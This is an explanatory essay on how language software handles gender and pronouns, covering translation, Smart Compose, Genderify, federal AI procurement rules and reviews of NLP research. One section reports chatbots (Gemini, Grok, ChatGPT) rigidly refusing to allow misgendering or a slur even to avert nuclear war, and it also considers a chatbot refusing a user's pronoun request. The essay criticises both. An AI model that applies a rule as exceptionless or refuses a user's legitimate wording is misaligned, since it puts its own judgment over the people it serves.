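Suppose three people who use *they* in English want to translate "I am happy" into French. One would write *content.e*, another *content*, and the third *content* on some days and *contente* on others. A program that always writes *content.e* suits the first person but shows the second person's gender in a way they did not choose. If it always writes *content* instead, it hides the first person's gender. *Je suis de bonne humeur* ("I am in a good mood") would misgender none of them, but the first person would lose a form that expresses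 who they are.

The English text doesn't show which forms to use, because all three people have the same pronoun, so a program has to get that information from the user. Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users set how the program handles pronouns and, where that isn't possible, choosing the option least likely to misgender, such as neutral wording. A setting works best for people who translate their own words. A journalist translating an article about an American actor may know that the actor uses *they* but not which French endings the actor would want, and the actor may never have thought about it.

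A person's choice of pronoun in one language also does not determine their choice in another. Some of the German speakers in the survey by Lauscher and colleagues used *er* ("he") in German but a neutral pronoun in English. If one of them writes a German blog post with masculine forms throughout, a program that translates a passage about them into English with *he* follows the German but gets their English pronoun wrong.

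## What companies and governments ask of products

Google was stricter about gendered pronouns in its email service than in its translation service. Gmail's Smart Compose suggests endings to sentences as the user types. *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*, a Reuters report carried by Global News in November 2018, describes how a company researcher discovered a problem with the feature that January, when it followed the researcher's sentence "I am meeting an investor next week" with the suggestion "Do you want to meet him?"

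A Google team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds for gender bias in Smart Compose, but none proved unbiased or worthwhile, so the team blocked gendered pronouns from its suggestions. Google told Mashable, a technology news site, that the block was in place when Smart Compose launched in May 2018. The block affected fewer than 1% of suggestions. Google extended it to Smart Reply, which offers short ready-made answers, and LinkedIn also avoided gendered pronouns in its reply tool.

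The block on gendered pronouns inconvenienced users little, because Smart Compose only saves a few keystrokes and anyone who wants *him* can type it. It prevents wrong guesses about non-binary investors as well as women. But it also withholds *her* when the email has already called Maria *she* three times. The rule also didn't cover gendered nouns in other products, and the predictive keyboards of Google and Apple still completed *police* as *policeman*.

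Programs that write longer texts cannot leave out pronouns so easily. Agolo, a New York company, made software that summarized business documents but could not always tell which name a pronoun referred to. Its summaries therefore included several sentences from the original so that readers could work it out.

### Genderify's guesses from names

Genderify, a service that launched in July 2020, guessed people's gender from a name, username or email address. Its makers offered it mainly for marketing, for example to sort a customer database. Users soon posted its results online, and The Verge's *Service that uses AI to identify gender based on names* (2020) reports several of them:

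| Input | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Meghan Smith | 39.6% | 60.4% |
| Dr. Meghan Smith | 75.9% | 24.1% |
| Mrs Joan smith | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| test@test.com | 96.9% | 3.1% |

Adding "Dr." raised the program's odds that Meghan Smith was a man nearly fivefold, from about 0.66 to 3.15. That would be correct only if men called Meghan Smith used the title nearly five times as often as women of that name. More likely, the program had picked up the stereotype that doctors are men. The result for "Mrs" is harder to explain by a stereotype and suggests that the program was also bad at its task. According to The Register, another technology news site, the program labeled the company's chief operating officer, a woman named Arevik Gasparyan, as a man with over 91% confidence.

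Genderify's two percentages always added up to 100, so the service could not indicate that someone might be non-binary. When a user asked about this, Gasparyan replied that the service relied on existing databases with two genders. She said the company was looking for ways to separate names from gender identity, although the product's sole function was to guess gender from names. The company shut Genderify down within days.

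Similar services that infer gender from names continued to operate. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (Santamaría and Mihaljević, 2018) had already compared five of them on 7,076 names, counting wrong answers separately from names that a service declined to classify. Declining is better than guessing, but it only helps people whose names are ambiguous; a non-binary person named Margaret would still be confidently classified as female.

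### Gemini and the nuclear apocalypse

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini drew criticism for inaccurate images, including one that showed a Black man among the US Founding Fathers. Google paused the image generator, and users began to look for odd answers in Gemini's text. Kleinman's BBC article *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix* describes the best-known one. A user asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent trans woman, if that were the only way to avoid a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini answered that it would "never" be acceptable, but Jenner replied that it would be fine in those circumstances.

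Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called Gemini's responses "extremely alarming". But the Daily Dot, an online news outlet, reported that his own chatbot, Grok, gave nearly the same answer when others asked it the question. In 2023, ChatGPT had likewise answered that people must not say a racial slur even to prevent a nuclear war.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and added, "We got it wrong" (Hetzner, 2024, *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*). In the passages Hetzner quotes, Pichai does not single out the answer about Jenner.

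That answer was wrong, whatever one's position on pronouns. Hardly anyone who objects to misgendering thinks it worse than the death of millions, and Jenner did not. The models had apparently learned "do not misgender people" as a rule without exceptions, much as ChatGPT had with slurs. Grok made the same mistake, so the politics of Google's staff cannot fully explain it, though critics had also accused Grok of copying ChatGPT's answers.

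The screenshots are weak evidence of how often this happened. Some users got a more nuanced reply from Grok, and *Google AI*, a hostile article in the conservative magazine The New American, quotes Gemini as calling the question "a complex one" right after answering "no". The question also doesn't test whether a chatbot uses the right pronouns in ordinary writing. A model could pass or fail it regardless of whether it calls Alex *they* or *he* in letters.

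### What the executive order requires

In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 23, 2025, Trump (2025) complains that an AI model told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order does not name the model. It presents the case as one of three examples of harm from "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it also lists "transgenderism" and the distortion of "factual information about race or sex".

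These passages explain the order's purpose. The binding part instructs the heads of federal agencies to buy only language models that developers have built according to two principles:

- *Truth-seeking.* Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.
- *Ideological neutrality.* Models must not manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

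The order does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else, and it gives private individuals no right to sue. It never mentions pronouns, so how it applies to them depends on whether an official regards a pronoun as an ideological judgment and on who asked for the pronoun.

Suppose an agency's employee tells a chatbot that Alex uses *they* and asks for a reference letter. Even if *they* expresses a judgment, the user prompted it, so the neutrality principle seems to allow it. If nobody has stated Alex's pronouns and the chatbot writes *they* by default, the user did not prompt the choice. The company could still comply by disclosing the default, because the order lets vendors meet this principle by publishing their instructions to the model. A chatbot that refuses the employee's request to write *he* for Alex comes closest to the example about nuclear war. Even that policy might formally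 comply if the company disclosed it, though an agency could buy another product.

### Where the federal rules stood in late 2026

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president. Its director issued them on December 11, 2025, in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

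The memo mainly requires paperwork. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, instructions for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. For riskier uses, an agency can ask for more, such as the results of tests with *prompt pairs*, matched questions on politically opposed topics. The memo does not address gender or pronouns. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the memo bans no particular model. Critics writing for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, object that vendors evaluate themselves and that the requirements largely don't apply to existing contracts.

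Three agencies then wrote their own versions. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a complete contract clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, revised its clause after complaints from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, as Will reported in August 2026 in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) covers the final text. The Pentagon issued its guidance last, as Harper reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

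| Agency and date | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy, May 8, 2026 | Answers that favor no party, ideology or viewpoint "absent a user's explicit request"; tests for ideological and demographic bias; the department can withhold payment |
| GSA, effective October 19, 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective; the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend use at any time |
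| Pentagon, October 20, 2026 | Compliance with the order and the memo; contract templates that officials can adapt |

The agencies differ most on neutrality. The Department of Energy made it a condition of payment, but exempted the contracts under which outside organizations run its laboratories. GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the GSA clause covers products in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. A formal rulemaking is still to follow. GSA also limited what a contractor can owe for shutting down a rejected system to 25% of the affected order.

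The Department of Energy's clause does not mention pronouns. Its test for demographic bias could help non-binary people, since a model that gets *he* and *she* right but *they* wrong treats one group worse. But an official could also classify an unrequested *they* as "unsolicited ideological content." A cautious company might remove such wording without being asked, but there is no evidence yet on whether any has.

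Other governments have regulated spelling. Since April 2024, Bavaria has barred its authorities, including schools and universities, from using gender stars, colons and similar marks inside words. The rule applies to official writing, not to software itself. A Bavarian office could not send out a chatbot's letter containing *Tierarzt\*in* ("vet"), but it could use the paired forms, *Tierärztinnen und Tierärzte*. Because paired forms mention only women and men, neutral wording is the remaining way to include non-binary people.

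### Company rules and a test of chatbot answers

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behavior. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in the 2025 version, including "Uphold fairness", "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view". The last is a default that users can change.

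These general principles do not settle which pronoun to write. Someone who thinks misgendering Alex is unfair can cite the rule on fairness, while someone who thinks *they* expresses a contested view can cite the rule on objectivity. The documents also describe intentions, and Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* warns that its model Claude might not always live up to the ideals in the text. Tests are better evidence of what the products do. In 2025 tests, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet nearly always used declared neopronouns correctly in single sentences.

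A model can get every pronoun right and still describe people in ways they dislike. *Trans people framed as medical or legal issues* (Parsons, 2026) reports an investigation by QueerAF, a British LGBTQ news outlet. QueerAF and the researcher Chloe Turner put 168 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which gave 504 answers. The questions came from a survey of QueerAF's readers and covered history, safety, healthcare, politics and personal experience. In 94% of the answers, QueerAF found at least one legal or medical term, such as the name of a law, a court ruling or a diagnosis.

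The 94% figure is less striking than it looks, because even a long answer counts if it contains one term, and a question about healthcare can hardly be answered without one. When asked why some people are transgender, all three chatbots mentioned biological factors along with psychological or social ones, which is a natural reply to a question about causes. Without a comparison, for example with answers to similar questions about gay people or immigrants, the figure cannot show that chatbots treat trans people differently from other groups.

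Turner's interpretation does not depend on the exact percentage. She argues that the chatbots' "neutral middle" is not neutral, because it relies on courts and clinics and leaves out what trans people know about their own lives. QueerAF's *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026) adds that models learn from whatever appears most often, so they can easily miss people who rarely appear in the data. An answer can therefore be accurate and cite respected institutions but still give only one side's account.

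Conservative critics see the opposite bias. In *Promoters of homosexuality insist AI censor ‘homophobia’ but allow ‘gay’ expression*, Segrest (June 2026) attacked LGBTQ advocates' advice on AI. The article's summary mocks a warning against conflating "woman" with "estrogen" and refers to a trans woman as a "man who thinks he's a woman".

### Should software use the pronouns people declare?

The argument for using declared pronouns has four steps:

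1. Someone who has declared pronouns has told the program which words to use, so it does not need to guess.
2. Other pronouns often upset that person.
3. Using the declared ones costs other people little.
4. A program should avoid upsetting people when it can do so at little cost.

The first step is hard to dispute. Studies of misgendering in daily life support the second, though they did not measure the effect of software separately. Opponents mostly reject the third. Someone who believes that *he* and *she* indicate a person's sex thinks it is false to call a trans woman *she*, so a program that writes *she* in their email makes them say something they believe is false.

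Defenders can reply by comparing pronouns with titles. An atheist can call a priest "Father" without accepting the priest's authority, and readers do not take the title as a sign of faith. The comparison is imperfect because many people hear *she* as a statement about sex. It works much better for *they* and *xe*, which do not describe anyone as male or female. Someone who thinks pronouns should follow sex can still write "Alex left their coat" without saying anything false about Alex's sex.

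The argument for neutrality starts from the disagreement itself:

1. People disagree about whether pronouns should follow a person's sex or their stated gender.
2. A program that uses declared pronouns acts on one of these views.
3. A program that serves the whole public, especially a government's, should not take sides by default.
4. So it should not use declared pronouns by default.

It is hard to decide what a program should write instead. Choosing pronouns by sex adopts the other view, as Segrest's *he* does. A program also seldom has that information, so it would have to guess from names, as Genderify did. Using *they* for everybody would override the wishes of most women and men. Avoiding pronouns is the only neutral option, and only if the program does it for everyone. This worked in Smart Compose because it had little to write, but it makes a biography clumsy.

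A program that writes *xe* because Aamari asked for it is following Aamari's choice, as it does when it spells an unusual name correctly. A defender of neutrality can answer that some unequal treatment is unavoidable, and that *xe*, unlike *they*, exists largely to express a view of gender. That is a fair point about where the word comes from, but the program can use the word without asserting that this view is correct. If a user asks about the view, the program can describe the disagreement.

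Neutrality is a better argument against programs that correct their users. Some of the people surveyed for MisgenderMender also objected to such programs. If an employee asks a chatbot to replace *they* with *he* in a letter about Alex, the chatbot shouldn't lecture them, but complying silently could spread a mistake that the employee would want to fix. The chatbot can mention once that the earlier documents use *they*, and then do as the employee decides. The employee is then responsible for the wording, as if they had typed it.

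## How research papers define gender

Many research papers about gender bias do not define "gender", and rules for AI products often do not either. Since 2017, several researchers have examined what these papers assume about gender, some by reading more than a hundred of them.

*Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing* (Larson, 2017) mainly discusses programs that guess an author's gender from their writing. (Natural language processing is the research field behind language software.) To train such a program, researchers need texts by people whose gender they know, but many did not explain how they knew it. One team searched for Twitter users through fraternities, sororities and men's and women's hygiene products, and labelled about 500 users as men and 500 as women. The team then trained a program to predict these labels from tweets. It could not tell from the results whether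 a label was wrong, or whether two labels were too few, because it had already given every user one of the two.

Larson asked researchers to do four things:

- State what they mean by gender.
- Use gender as a variable only if the research question requires it.
- Explain how they decided each person's gender.
- Respect the difficulty some people have in answering a question about their gender.

Larson says the best way to learn people's gender is to ask them. In an earlier study, Larson gave participants an empty text box and received eight different labels, including "Fem" and "Cis Male". Larson then grouped the labels into "Gender F" and "Gender M", so the analysis still had two categories, but readers could see the grouping and object to it.

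A reviewer warned that the advice to avoid gender might discourage developers from checking their systems for bias. Larson agreed that such checks need gender as a category.

### Gender in photographs

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, studied *automatic gender recognition*, software that assigns a gender to a person in a photograph or video. Keyes found 58 papers on it from 1995 to 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences, and checked each for three assumptions about gender. The assumption that there are only two genders appeared in 94.8% of the papers, that gender cannot change in 72.4%, and that it depends on visible physical features in 60.3%.

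The last two figures are lower partly because many papers used gender only to test a general method and hardly discussed it. Among papers specifically about gender recognition, 82.1% treated gender as physical. One team found a picture labelled "female" and wrote, "we suspect it is a man in a wig", without considering that the person might be trans.

Keyes also read 12 papers that used such software for other research, mostly on social media. None mentioned trans people or the software's assumptions about gender. One team compared the software's labels with words in users' own Twitter profiles. The software labeled 82% of those who used words such as *wife* or *mom* as female, and 86% of those who used words such as *husband* or *dad* as male.

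### Gender in papers on language

Cao and Daumé applied a similar method to language research. They drew a random sample of about 150 papers that mention "gender" from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. Only 22 of these were about coreference, although Weber and colleagues later described the whole sample that way. Cao and Daumé asked each question only of the papers to which it applied, so the percentages have different bases:

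| Assumption or practice | All papers | Coreference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes two genders | 92.8% of 84 | 94.4% of 18 |
| Assumes that a person's gender never changes | 94.5% of 74 | 100% of 14 |
| Distinguishes people's gender from the gender of words | 11.1% of 27 | 5.5% of 18 |
| Considers neopronouns or *they* for a specific person | 3.5% of 56 | 7.1% of 14 |

The 7.1% figure represents a single paper. Few papers stated that gender never changes, but many assumed it, for example by treating a user's current gender as their gender when they wrote their old posts. The papers that assumed there are only two genders included earlier work by Daumé.

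Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, read 176 papers on gender bias in two rounds. They took the first 126 from existing bibliographies in the summer of 2020. In September 2021, they searched for papers from 2020 and 2021 with the keywords "gender", "bias" and "NLP", and randomly chose 50 of the 85 suitable results. A paper could receive several labels:

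| Label | First round (126 papers) | Second round (50 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only women and men | 118 (94%) | 41 (82%) |
| Does not define gender, but the methods imply a definition | 62 (49%) | 24 (48%) |
| Includes more than two genders in its thinking and its methods | 1 (1%) | 4 (8%) |

In the first round, eight papers did not receive the "only women and men" label, seven of them because the reviewers could not tell what the paper meant by gender. In the second round, nine papers included more than two genders, at least in theory.

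The share of papers that mentioned non-binary people without changing their method also rose, from about a fifth in the first round to about a third in the second. These mentions were often in a footnote or a section on limitations. One team explained that it assumed two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets". Researchers can carry such an assumption from one dataset to the next without anyone defending it.

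Some papers also excluded trans men and women. Several used word lists that treat *uterus* and *testosterone* as gendered by definition, and one called the sentence "he gave birth" nonsensical, although some trans men give birth.

In an earlier study of news articles, Devinney and colleagues set up a category for people who are neither men nor women, but found that it mostly contained groups of women and men together. They had to look for a different collection of texts that had enough non-binary people in it.

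### Papers on LGBTQ people

Weber and colleagues instead collected papers that explicitly discuss LGBTQ people. They searched the ACL Anthology for terms such as *queer*, *lesbian* and *transgender*. The search returned 3,864 entries, including many duplicates and some papers by authors named Gay. After sorting these by hand and adding papers they knew of or found elsewhere, they had 86. One person read each paper, and a second person checked 11.

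Pronouns were the largest topic, with 25 papers. Another 13 examined stereotypes or missing data, and 12 examined programs that wrongly flag words such as *gay* as insults. About 77% of the papers covered English, and 17% covered German, the next most common language.

Few researchers involved the people affected. Of 15 papers on detecting hate speech and similar language, only three included LGBTQ people in the work. In translation research, one exception was a workshop where intersex and non-binary representatives discussed how they wanted translations to refer to them.

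Only two papers dealt with reducing bias in language models. One team had a model rewrite sentences without the words that made them disrespectful, and the other trained a model on texts that contradict stereotypes. This count understates the work on reducing bias, because the review puts programs that rewrite gendered text in its translation category. Still, Weber and colleagues conclude that researchers demonstrate bias far more often than they reduce it.

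### Why the figures do not form a trend

The shares of papers that assume two genders (94.8%, 92.8%, 94% and 82%) are hard to compare, so they are weak evidence that the field changed little until 2020 and then improved quickly. The first figure comes from research on photographs, and the second from papers that mention gender for any reason, including many that try to guess authors' gender. Only the last two describe research on gender bias, but they come from different kinds of search, and the 12-point drop between them amounts to six papers out of 50.

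The 2026 review cannot extend this series because Weber and colleagues did not count how many papers assume two genders. Their search also favored papers that do not, since it excluded any study that compares *he* with *she* and never mentions LGBTQ people. The number of papers on LGBTQ people can therefore grow while most research on gender bias stays the same. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) describes such a split, in which most papers on "gender bias" still compare cisgender women and men, while work on everybody else appears separately under an LGBTQ label.

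The reviews are also not independent. Cao and Daumé's study was the only paper in Devinney's first round that included trans people in both its theory and its methods, and it appears again in the 2026 review, which Devinney helped write. Establishing a trend would require equal random samples from each year, found with the same search terms and coded with the same questions.

### What pronoun studies leave out

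Weber and colleagues found hardly any research on speech technology for LGBTQ people. The archive's only project on recognizing their speech was a recurring competition in India that included transgender speakers among other groups, but none of its papers discussed gender. Elsewhere, three studies used recordings of trans and non-binary speakers to create synthetic voices that listeners perceive as non-binary. It is hard to test whether speech recognition works equally well for these speakers, because few datasets identify them and publishing that information could endanger their privacy.

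Misgendering can also occur when software summarizes or translates speech. Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, had male and female synthetic voices read passages on stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral topics to five models that answer in speech. When asked for the speaker's gender, the models tended to answer based on the topic instead of the voice. The worst model gave the wrong gender 90% of the time when voice and topic clashed and 2% of the time when they matched.

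Liu and colleagues name the erasure of non-binary people as a possible harm, but they used no non-binary voices and excluded answers that did not clearly mean "male" or "female". This would have excluded the reply "I can't tell", which may be the best answer. They also treat the voice as proof of the speaker's gender. A model that followed this rule could misgender a trans woman with a low voice.

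The label "non-binary" also doesn't suit everyone who is neither a man nor a woman. Hobbs (2025), in *Theories of “Sexuality” in Natural Language Processing Bias Research*, notes that some identities, such as *hijra* in South Asia and *Two-Spirit* in Indigenous North American cultures, blur the line between gender and sexuality. These identities don't fit well in a test that lists genders and sexualities separately. Researchers also confuse gender and sexuality by accident. Of the 55 papers on sexuality bias that Hobbs reviewed, one gave "non-binary" as an example of a sexual orientation.

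Weber and colleagues suggest that competitions could draw researchers to study identities outside Western categories. A Spanish competition on detecting hopeful messages, which began with messages about LGBTQ people, attracted eight papers in 2023 and 16 in 2024.

Pronoun studies also rarely consider *intersectionality*, how different forms of discrimination combine. Devinney and colleagues found that most papers analyzed each kind of bias separately, and that the exceptions mostly dealt with race and gender in the United States. Averages for gender or race alone can hide serious failures. Commercial gender recognition, for example, was especially inaccurate for dark-skinned women. Most pronoun tests describe a person only by a name or an occupation, so they cannot show whether a model misgenders Black or disabled non-binary people more often than others.

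Finally, some people do not want software to classify them. They may leave the gender question on a form blank or write in a deliberately ambiguous way. Weber and colleagues call this *refusal* and note that it is difficult to study because people who avoid labels are hard to include in a labeled dataset. A program that requires a pronoun before it will write about Alex does not allow refusal. Data & Society's *Data in Visibility* describes the dilemma behind refusal: data systems that overlook queer people harm them, but being visible in the data exposes them to surveillance and privacy breaches.

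### Are better categories the right goal?

Keyes argues that adding more categories cannot make automatic gender recognition inclusive. Developers could add photographs of trans people and a "non-binary" label, but the software would still assign gender based on appearance, while only people themselves know their own gender. Keyes therefore calls an inclusive system that defines people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms".

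In *Counting the Countless*, an essay in the magazine Real Life, Keyes extends the objection to data science as a whole. Keyes's reason, quoted in e-flux Conversations' *Why Data Science Is a Profound Threat for Queer People*, is that trans lives depend on fluidity, context and autonomy, which administrative systems work against. In *Queer Data*, Guyan (2022) sees a tension rather than a simple threat, because data about queer people fixes categories that a queer approach to data would question.

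In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado finds a related problem in methods for word embeddings, which treat bias as either present or absent and the relation between genders as symmetrical. Hard debiasing, for example, moves *he* and *she* to mirror-image positions. Adding a third gender label would not remove these assumptions.

The opposing view is that failures must be measured before anyone will repair them. Catherine D'Ignazio, a co-author of the book *Data Feminism*, told News Is Out (2024) that people need data to convince those who control resources. Amelia Dogan, a researcher at D'Ignazio's university, replied that queer people often do not get the resources even after proving that they exist. The small number of papers on reducing bias in language models supports Dogan's point, but measurement sometimes leads to repairs, as with a grammar corrector that rejected singular *they*.

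Keyes's objection is convincing for software that guesses the gender of real people, but it hardly applies to most pronoun tests. WinoPron, for example, compares *xe* with *she* in sentences about invented counselors and patients, so a developer can find and fix a failure with *xe* without deciding anyone's gender.

Checking a hiring program is harder, because an employer has to know which applicants are non-binary to find out whether the program rejects them more often. The employer can ask, let people decline, and store the answers separately from the applications. But if ten of 1,000 applicants are non-binary and four of them decline to answer, one more rejection among the remaining six raises the measured rejection rate by about 17 percentage points. With so few people, publishing the result could also reveal who they are.
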